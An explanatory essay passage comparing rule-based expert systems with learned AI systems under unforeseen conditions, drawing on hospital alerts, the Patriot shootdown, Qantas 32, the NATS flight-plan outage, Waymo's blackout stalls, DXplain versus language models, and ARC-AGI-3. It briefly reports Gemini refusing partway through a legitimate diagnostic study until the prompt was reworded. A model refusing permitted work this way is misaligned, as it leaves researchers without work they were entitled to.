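The critic has a clear advantage in the first row and perhaps a small one in the second. It also gives users regular practice, which addresses Woods's worry about lost skill. But users have to do the whole job themselves, so the critic saves them less time. The critic also has to comment selectively, because users who receive many pointless objections will probably start to ignore all its objections.

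Neither design helps in the third row. A doctor in January 1978 who had read about the windstorm might have suspected the fungus in a patient who had never been to the San Joaquin Valley. A critic with MYCIN's kind of rules would have flagged that diagnosis, and the doctor could have dismissed the warning because the storm's dust could have carried the fungus. A doctor who had not heard about the storm would probably have proposed the usual treatment for a more common infection, and the critic would not have flagged it.

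## What happened when rule-based systems met unforeseen conditions in service?

Accident reports cannot show how often rule-based systems fail, because they do not cover the time when systems run without an accident. Surveys of systems in everyday use are a better guide, but researchers have done few of them.

### How many expert systems survived?

For *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (MIS Quarterly, 1995), Gill telephoned the owners of commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. About a third of the systems were still thriving in 1992. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. If the rate was constant, the loss was about 20% a year, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

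Gill's analysis suggests that companies dropped the short-lived systems mainly for managerial reasons, and that the systems had not generally missed their technical or economic targets. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities shifted.

Brittleness could underlie some of these reasons, even though it does not appear to be why most early expert systems fell out of use. People may refuse to use a system because they have seen it give absurd answers. A system will also go out of date after its developers leave, and XCON's team had to change about half of its rules every year. Owners also judged technical performance against the original targets, which covered only the cases the builders had in mind.

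*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more positive. It found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. Both surveys can be right, because people tend to publish a paper about a system while it is new and working, and few write another when their employer switches it off. The records show that the technology was useful in many businesses, but not what proportion of the systems lasted.

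The collapse of the companies that sold the technology is even weaker evidence of brittleness. For *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) interviewed more than 20 people connected with the industry. She blames the collapse on inexperienced managers, products that did not fit customers' existing computers, and a failure to see that cheap personal computers would replace specialised machines. Her title comes from a remark she heard in the industry that people stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded. If so, some of the systems that survived were no longer counted as expert systems.

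### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Of the systems in use today, the alerts in hospital record systems most closely resemble MYCIN. Specialists decide what message an alert should show and when, and programmers write this as an if-then rule. For example, the heart drug amiodarone can damage the thyroid gland, so a rule may remind the doctor to order a thyroid test if a patient taking the drug has not had one recently.

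In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions in such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Alert | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone | Another system changed the drug's internal code | The alert stopped appearing |
| Lead tests for young children | Someone edited the rule by accident | The alert stopped appearing |
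| Many different alerts | The hospital upgraded its record software | Alerts appeared for the wrong patients |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | An outside drug classification system malfunctioned | The alert recommended a drug to patients already taking one |

In all four cases the medical knowledge was still correct. Three rules failed because something they depended on, such as a code or another program, changed, although the rule's author had assumed it would stay the same. The fourth, the lead-test alert, failed because of a change to the rule itself.

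The thyroid alert failed for more than three years before anyone noticed. Patients who already had the old code in their records kept triggering it, so the number of alerts fell gradually. A doctor who sees no alert will normally assume the patient doesn't need the test. Unwanted alerts annoy people, so they are much easier to spot.

A hospital could find some of these failures by counting alerts. If an alert normally appears about 20 times a day, the chance of a day without any is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, so a single day with none would justify a check. A slow decline like the one in the thyroid alert is harder to distinguish from a real change in prescribing.

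The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had one at least every year. The survey was small, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. It also counted hospitals that had malfunctions, so it does not show what proportion of alerts were faulty at any given time. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, that malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' existing checks do not catch them before they reach users.

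Even so, *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* reports that research on such alert systems generally finds benefits, including fewer medication errors and more timely diagnosis.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, from a range of healthcare organisations, in which rules mishandled the way a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or through the skin. A rule usually refers to a list of these routes, and a common cause of trouble was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. For example, if a rule that warns about a dangerous drug combination has eye drops on its list, the doctor gets a warning about a patient who is using eye drops and is in no danger. The malfunctions also included alerts that should have appeared and did not.

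### Judging expert systems by other software

The three accidents below involve software in a missile system, an airliner and air traffic control. The programs were conventional ones, not expert systems. Their engineers had written conditions and responses in advance, but the programs had no certainty factors or separate inference engine.

The systems in these accidents could respond only to conditions somebody had written down, which is what critics in the 1980s complained about in expert systems. If an unforeseen event defeats a written condition in a missile system, a similar condition in an expert system could fail for the same reason. The accidents don't show how often expert systems would fail, or how hard it is to get rules from specialists or combine uncertain evidence. In some ways they are an easier test for rules than medicine, since engineers could define a flight plan or a sensor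 reading far more exactly than a doctor can define a symptom.

### Patriot and the silent transponder

Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 Iraq war, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by comparing a target's flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria, according to the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). One criterion was whether the target failed to answer an electronic identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world.

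The rule therefore depended on friendly aircraft answering the signal. If one did not answer, only its flight path and a few other characteristics could distinguish it from a missile, and the criteria allowed for many kinds of flight path.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. The aircraft's identification equipment was not replying, most likely because its power supply had failed, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have requested a second, simpler identification code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

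Nobody corrected the error in time. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

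American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command said the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed about the transponder but listed seven other contributory factors, including the broad criteria, which it thought should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The minister's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (2004), also named the criteria and the rules on when crews could fire. The British account is more useful for designers, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe rule has to allow for that.

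On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

These errors were rare relative to the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But the error rate was much higher for a crew about to fire, because two of the 11 targets in this count, or 18%, were friendly aircraft.

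The two percentages differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. In a heavy attack, which the rule was designed for, the same error rate would have meant that a much smaller share of the targets were mistakes.

The board recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped only if operators had better information than the computer, and the board said that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It therefore also wanted to improve the links between air defence systems and fix the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

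People with more control can make the same mistake. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the downed jet ejected and survived. Aboard the cruiser, their jet had been labelled a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

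The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a summary carried by SeaWaves, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and crew members who did not challenge each other forcefully enough. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. These findings are mostly about people, so the incident is a weaker test of written rules than the Tornado shootdown. It does suggest that replacing an automatic decision with a human one would not have been enough to prevent the shootdowns of 2003.

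### Qantas flight 32 and its checklists

The Airbus A380 has a system that monitors the aircraft's equipment. When sensors detect faults, it displays a warning and a checklist for each one, starting with the most urgent. After the pilots complete a checklist, the next one appears. Of the three systems, this one looks most like an expert system, because specialists worked out the response to each fault beforehand.

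Anyone writing a checklist for one fault has to assume a lot about the rest of the aircraft. The writer can allow for some related faults but cannot write a different version for every combination. If 40 messages appear, there are already 780 pairs of checklists that might interfere with each other.

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its engines burst. Australian investigators later traced the burst to a badly made oil pipe, which had cracked and fed a fire inside the engine. Pieces of the disc tore through the left wing and cut wires and pipes, damaging the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems. Dozens of messages appeared in the cockpit.

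The pilots recovered the flight. There were five in the cockpit, because one captain was assessing the flight's captain and another was supervising the assessor. They stayed in a holding pattern near Singapore for about 50 minutes while they worked through the messages. They did not follow every instruction. Several messages concerned fuel, but the pilots decided not to pump more between tanks because they could not tell whether the pipes and tanks were intact.

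The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that the list of failures had overwhelmed him until he asked instead what still worked. The reactor procedures written after Three Mile Island take much the same approach.

The pilots also had to change what they entered into the program that calculates landing distance, which produced no result when they first entered the damage. They knew that the runway was dry, so they removed the entries for a wet one, and the program then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed and stopped near the end of the runway, and nobody aboard was hurt. One engine would not shut down because of the cut wiring, and firefighters took about three hours to stop it.

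The checklists gave the pilots a lot of information about the damage, and most of their instructions were sensible, so it would be unfair to say the checklists failed. The hard part was deciding which instructions no longer made sense, and the pilots had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they could spend nearly an hour on a decision instead of a minute. Two extra captains also shared the work. The outcome shows that skilled people can cope with incomplete rules when they have time, but an ordinary crew might have found it harder.

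### Two places called DVL

NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, uses a program called FPRSA-R to process flight plans. A flight plan lists the waypoints, or named positions, along an aircraft's route. Before the plan reaches NATS, a European system adds more waypoints. FPRSA-R then has to pick out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace.

According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program looks for the waypoint where the aircraft enters UK airspace, then for the one where it leaves. The program accepts an exit point only if its name was also in the airline's original plan. Otherwise, it tries the next waypoint along the route.

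This works as long as each name in a plan refers to one place. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, and the industry tries to keep waypoints with the same name far apart.

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program received the plan of a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

| Step | Waypoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APSOV | Accepted as the entry point |
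| 2 | SITET | Rejected as the exit point, because the European system had added it |
| 3 | ETRAT | Rejected for the same reason |
| 4 | DVL (Deauville, in northern France) | Accepted, because the original plan contained "DVL" |

The "DVL" in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The program now had a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and shut itself down so that no false data would reach the controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. Both were down within about 20 seconds.

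Engineers took nearly six hours to restore automatic processing, partly because of another rule. The message system that fed FPRSA-R kept each plan in a queue until it received confirmation that FPRSA-R had processed it. FPRSA-R could not process the faulty plan, so whenever engineers restarted it, the message system sent the same plan and FPRSA-R shut down again.

| Time | Who acted | What happened |
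|---|---|---|
| 08:59 | Engineer on site | Tried to restart the software |
| 09:06 | System specialist at home | Began to help remotely |
| 11:47 | System specialist | Reached the site, then tried to restart the hardware |
| 11:53 | NATS's most expert engineer for this system | Joined the effort |
| 12:39 | Frequentis Comsoft, which made both programs | Received its first call |
| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft | Told NATS how to isolate the faulty plan |
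| 14:27 | NATS | Restarted automatic processing |

In the meantime, staff could type in only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with around 800 for the program at busy times, so NATS had to restrict the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident. When the program failed, it raised an alarm immediately and gave no wrong answers, as its designers intended, whereas the thyroid alert in Boston failed silently for years.

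### Was the flight plan really unforeseeable?

In its first public account, NATS described an "extremely rare set of circumstances". Its own final investigation found that the failure required six features of the flight plan to coincide, and that this combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the program had processed since 2018. NATS argued that nobody can foresee and test every scenario.

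Random testing would have been impractical. If such a plan turns up once in 15 million, testers would need to run about 45 million ordinary plans for a 95% chance of meeting one. But anyone who suspected that repeated names might cause trouble could have written a few plans with repeated names and tried them.

NATS had suspected this, and its design document required the program to handle duplicate waypoints. Frequentis Comsoft told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the code had been more complex than expected and that the programmers had missed this requirement. The panel expected both companies to have checked that the finished program met the document's requirements.

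An earlier version of the program had a safeguard. In June 2024 NATS tested the 2018 version and found that it would have detected that the result was nonsensical, sent the plan to a person and carried on with the others. NATS had not known that this check existed. The new version that Frequentis Comsoft wrote in 2021, when NATS was changing how it managed some of its airspace, did not have it.

This discovery also weakens one of NATS's arguments. NATS had told the panel that shutting down was the safest choice, because the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that passing the plan to a person was impossible. The 2018 version would have passed the plan to a person. The panel had already concluded that the system should be able to set a faulty plan aside.

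NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the program's capacity by hand. Over the five years the program had been in service, that comes to about £54 million, less than the cost of the one failure. But NATS expected so much typing to introduce more errors, and the panel accepted that the extra staff were not justified. Calling the manufacturer sooner would have cost almost nothing. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it found the solution within half an hour of the call, which came four hours after the failure.

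### Sorting the causes

The next table groups the causes into missing rules, missing vocabulary, stale rules and organisational failure. Stale rules are those that no longer fit current conditions, and organisational failure covers failures by the people who build, test, maintain and use a system.

| Case | Missing rule | Missing vocabulary | Stale rule | Organisational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
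| Early expert systems dropped by 1992 | Unknown | Unknown | Likely in some, after their developers left | The main reason, according to Gill |
| Alerts in Boston | None | None | The drug's code had changed | Nobody checked that alerts still appeared |
| Alerts and medication routes | None | Lists grouped together routes that needed different treatment | None | Not clear |
| Patriot | None for a friendly aircraft that could not reply | "No reply" covered enemies, broken equipment and missing codes | None, but the criteria did not fit Iraq | Missing codes, poor communications, and training that did not cover false alarms |
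| Qantas 32 | No checklist for this combination of faults | Sensors could not show the extent of the damage | None | A factory defect caused the burst, but not the gaps in the checklists |
| Flight plans | Programmers missed the rule for duplicate names | "DVL" stood for two places | None | Poor checking, a lost safeguard and a late call to the manufacturer |

Organisational failure is the best-supported explanation. It is the main finding of the only survey that followed expert systems over several years, and it contributed to the Patriot shootdown, the flight-plan failure and at least some of the faulty alerts. Missing rules and missing vocabulary each appear in all three accidents, usually together. The evidence for stale rules comes mainly from hospitals, where codes and drug lists change constantly.

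This ranking should be treated with caution for three reasons. Investigators look for problems that somebody can fix, and it is easier to recommend better training than to ask designers to anticipate every event. The groups also overlap. For example, NATS's missing rule was a gap in the program, but it was there because two companies had not checked the code properly. Finally, three well-known accidents are not a representative sample.

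Still, in all three accidents somebody had known about the kind of event that caused the trouble, but that knowledge had not reached the program, or the people using it, in a form they could act on. The coalition had procedures for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure. Aircraft designers have to plan for engines that burst. NATS had asked for a program that could handle duplicate names. The California windstorm, by contrast, surprised even the specialists.

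## Do systems that learn from data cope better?

Programmers and specialists hand-wrote the conditions for all the systems in the previous section. The developers of a learned system instead collect examples, such as X-rays that doctors have already labelled. A training program then adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the system's answers match most of the labels. The system applies whatever patterns worked on those examples to new cases.

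### How a learned system goes wrong

Learning removes most of the gaps between rules. In the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no findings, a hundred rules covered only about 10% of the possible combinations. A simple learned system could give each finding a weight, add up the weights of the findings present, and diagnose an illness if the total passes a threshold. It would need only 21 numbers and would have an answer for every combination. But if no patient in the training data had a particular combination, nobody knows whether the answer for it is right.

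Systems that learn from data can do worse under distribution shift, when the cases they are used on differ from those they learned from. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The researchers also found that a network could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from with over 99% accuracy. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital, which was no help on X-rays from elsewhere.

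A system that learns from data may not become less confident when a case is unlike its training data. Suppose a network has to choose between three illnesses. It gives each one a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now suppose another case has the same features in a more extreme form, and the scores double to 8, 2 and 0. Confidence in the first illness rises to 99.7%, although the case is less like anything in the training data. The three percentages always add up to 100%, so the network can't assign any probability to an illness that is not on the list.

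A learned system with fixed inputs also has the vocabulary problem, since it could not take the California windstorm into account without an input for it. Large language models are less limited in this way because a doctor can describe the case to them in ordinary words.

### An expert system against two language models

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s and still maintains. Its knowledge base holds more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, with numbers describing how they are related. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compares DXplain with two language models, ChatGPT (version 4) and Gemini 1.5.

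The study used 36 difficult cases based on real patients at three academic medical centres. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each language model received the text of each case and had to rank at least 25 possible diagnoses. DXplain cannot read text, so six doctors marked the findings in the cases, and two of the researchers translated these into terms that DXplain recognises. A system succeeded on a case if the right diagnosis was among its first 25.

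| System | Successes without laboratory results, out of 36 | Successes with laboratory results | Right diagnosis in the first five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) |
| ChatGPT | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |

The results show that a program of 1980s design could perform about as well as the language models of early 2024 on hard cases. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that DXplain is better. The researchers work in the laboratory that develops DXplain, and two of them did the translating, though without knowing the diagnoses.

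The study is a weaker test of unanticipated cases than it appears, because all 36 diagnoses were already in DXplain's knowledge base. DXplain could not have diagnosed an illness missing from it. People had also translated each case into findings the program could use, which hid part of the vocabulary problem.

Even so, DXplain missed some cases for reasons that MYCIN's developers would have recognised. Its profile of one blood disorder, cryoglobulinaemia, lacked a test result that pointed to the disease. For a patient with a tear in the aorta, the program counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against that diagnosis. In other cases, the findings were so general that the program ranked common diseases above the rare one that the patient had. The researchers traced the first two errors to particular entries, which somebody can now correct. They describe language models as black boxes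 and have no comparable explanations for the cases that ChatGPT and Gemini missed.

Gemini also failed in a way that no rule-based program would. Halfway through its cases, it returned a message that it was only a language model and could not respond. It resumed after the researchers changed the first sentence of their instructions to "To the best of your ability as a language model".

The systems often missed different cases. Counting every version of the test, DXplain found the right diagnosis in 27 cases, and at least one language model found it in six of the other nine. Together they covered 33 of the 36 cases, or 92%, although a doctor would have had to read three long lists to benefit.

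Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, similarly found that traditional decision-support tools were still ahead of language models on rare diseases. Results like these date quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model scored 53 on a general index of ability in September 2026, against 30 for the company's previous model of that class, partly because it made up fewer facts. Both models are much newer than the Gemini 1.5 in Feldman's test, so a repeat of that test with newer models could well favour the language models.

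### Rules and learning behind the wheel

Driving simulators allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test a rule-based planner and a learned one in the same scene. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. The nuPlan benchmark, from the company Motional, recreates scenes from over 1,200 hours of recorded driving in four cities and scores planners out of 100.

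In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested a simple rule-based planner on the nuPlan driving benchmark. The planner considers 15 ways to continue along its lane, combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each a few seconds ahead, rates the results for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best. It scored about 92 out of 100 on the benchmark. The team's own learned planner was much better at predicting what the human driver had done in each scene, but scored only about 50 when it had to drive.

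Distribution shift helps to explain the difference. The learned planner was trained on positions that human drivers got into. When it drove, small errors carried the car into slightly different positions, where the planner's next decision was a little worse, so the car moved further and further from the training data.

Dauner's team won that year's nuPlan competition with a planner that combined rules and learning. The rules set the first two seconds of the planned path, and a learned part adjusted the rest. Because the car made a new plan long before the two seconds were up, the rules controlled practically all of its driving.

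Most nuPlan scenes are routine, however. In 2024 Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues created a new test, interPlan, by adding rarer events to some of them, such as roadworks, accident sites and pedestrians stepping into the road. Neither rule-based nor learned planners could get through it safely. For example, a planner that can move only slightly to either side of its lane cannot get around a crashed car that blocks the lane. The design that did best used a language model to choose the manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a rule-based planner to carry it out.

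Learned planners have since caught up on routine scenes. In 2025 a system called CaRL, trained by trial and error in a simulator, scored about 91 on nuPlan. The same year, Apple researchers trained a planner on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. It beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, without training on human driving. Both planners' training included recovering from their own mistakes, which the 2023 planner's training did not.

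Progress on rare scenes is harder to judge. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo released about 4,000 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. But researchers use the collection mainly to rank learned systems against one another, so it doesn't show whether they handle such scenes better than rules do. These collections, like the military exercises of the 1980s, also contain only situations that somebody has recorded or thought of.

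### When San Francisco's traffic lights went dark

Waymo's cars faced a rare event on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped mid-ride and stayed in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's designers had planned for dead traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice but does not take control, so the car has to wait for an answer.

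Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a fuller account.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights failed, and the cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began to call cars back because its own depots had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions |
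| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended its service |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a later summary of a city hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to count stops as cars.

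Even a few stopped cars can do serious harm. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, reports that at least three obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

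The cars detected their own uncertainty and requested help, which MYCIN could not do. This safeguard works well as long as cars need help at different times. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for its fleet, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request must wait 15 minutes. A single cause can therefore disable the safeguard for every car at once, just as the loss of one electricity supply can stop all of a reactor's pumps.

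The stopped cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, suggests that such a jam is difficult to clear if the company treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

This was hardly a failure of learning itself. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo's remedies support his view. The company now gets an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second remedy is much like the work of a knowledge engineer, because somebody noticed that the cars had no way to represent a citywide power cut and gave them a way to do so.

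### Games without instructions

Designers can at least imagine a power cut. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how a system copes without any instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how the game works by trial and error. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. A system's score depends partly on how many moves it makes compared with people.

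| Date in 2026 | Best frontier model | Score under standard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A system's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect from two similar settings with the company's previous model. Some of the earlier low scores therefore reflected poor memory as well as difficulty with new situations. The standard figure is better for comparing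 companies, but the higher figure is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember their own reasoning.

How Astra played matters more for the critics' arguments than its score does. Winograd and Flores had said that a program can use only the terms its builders choose, but Astra invented its own for each game. It wrote the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans in a compact notation, in which a short phrase might mean "shorten the orange arm to length two". In a separate test that let it write software, it began a maze game with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving guards and for checking its predictions against what happened. With the second harness, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels.

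These games may be less new to the models than they once were. Claude Opus 5 was the first of its line that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which the model improved much less. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. These results would fit distribution shift if Anthropic had trained the model on similar puzzles, but the test cannot show whether it did.

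Hand-built additions to a learned model can be as brittle as an expert system. In March, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on an environment its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that the latest models can work out unfamiliar rules, which no rule-based system of the 1980s could do. It provides much weaker evidence about how these models would handle real emergencies. The games have a definite goal and always respond to the same move in the same way, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. Players can also learn from mistakes, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not test the effect of cutting back the emergency pumps and then restart the accident. Everything that matters in a game eventually appears on the screen, but the gauges at Fukushima gave false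 readings.

### Have language models supplied the missing common sense?

McCarthy wanted programs with common sense, and Cyc's builders spent decades trying to write down the knowledge this requires. Language models learned much of the same knowledge from text, and some people conclude that the problem of giving programs common sense is solved.

The famous examples cannot settle whether systems that learn from data cope better. A modern language model would almost certainly recommend fluids for cholera, but so do many medical texts, and the story of the rusty car diagnosed with measles is also in print. A model that gets either example right may only be repeating the standard answer. A real test needs cases that nobody has written about, so the unpublished patient cases and the private puzzle games are more informative.

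In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) point out that brittleness affects systems trained on large amounts of data as much as it did the expert systems of the 1980s. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical goals, and argue that knowing a vast number of facts does not guarantee it. In their view, people get through most of the day by routine and use common sense when something unusual happens. A system therefore has to notice that its routine no longer fits and then find the relevant knowledge.

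They were writing before ChatGPT, and their statement that no system with a serious amount of common sense had ever emerged is harder to defend now. GPT-6 Astra detects when its predictions fail in a game and revises them. But their distinction still separates what language models have clearly gained from what remains uncertain. If the January 1978 outbreak happened again, a doctor could tell a language model about the windstorm, and the model would have the information that wind carries dust and that dust can carry a fungus. If the doctor didn't mention the storm, the model would have to raise the possibility itself, even though no storm had ever spread the disease so far before. Neither the medical comparisons nor the puzzle games test whether a model would do this.

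Language models' fluency makes their mistakes harder to catch. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that the models' diagnoses can look convincing even when the case does not support the reasoning. The omission in MYCIN's advice on cholera was obvious, but a language model that made the same omission might surround it with sensible remarks about rest and hygiene.

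Models are slowly getting better at declining questions they can't answer. One test of factual knowledge, scored from −100 to +100, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The best score of any model in late 2026 was 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, a model could score 54 by getting 70% right and 16% wrong and declining the rest. The questions have known answers, so the test measures whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge, which is easier than detecting that a situation is new to everyone.

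### Combining learning with rules

Since rule-based and learned systems fail in different ways, several groups have tried to combine them. The simplest arrangement uses a language model as a translator. Feldman and colleagues report early work in which a model picked out findings from medical notes and converted them into DXplain's vocabulary. This saves the doctor a tedious job, and DXplain can still show which findings support each diagnosis. But the translation would omit anything DXplain has no term for, such as a dust storm, and the doctor might assume that the program had considered it. The translator could reduce this risk by listing anything it could not convert.

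They also suggest using each system to check the other. When a language model finds a diagnosis that DXplain missed, DXplain's developers could ask the model for its reasons and look for errors in the knowledge base. When DXplain lists a diagnosis that the model left out, the doctor could ask the model to reconsider. These checks could have helped with the test result missing from the blood disorder's profile, but not with the three cases that every system missed.

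The best driving planner on interPlan already combined a language model with rules. Rules can also do a final check on a learned planner's output and reject any path that would hit something. Like the symptom-based procedures for reactors, this check does not depend on why the path is dangerous. But it still needs sensors that detect the obstacle, and if it rejects every path, the car will stop where it is and may block an ambulance.

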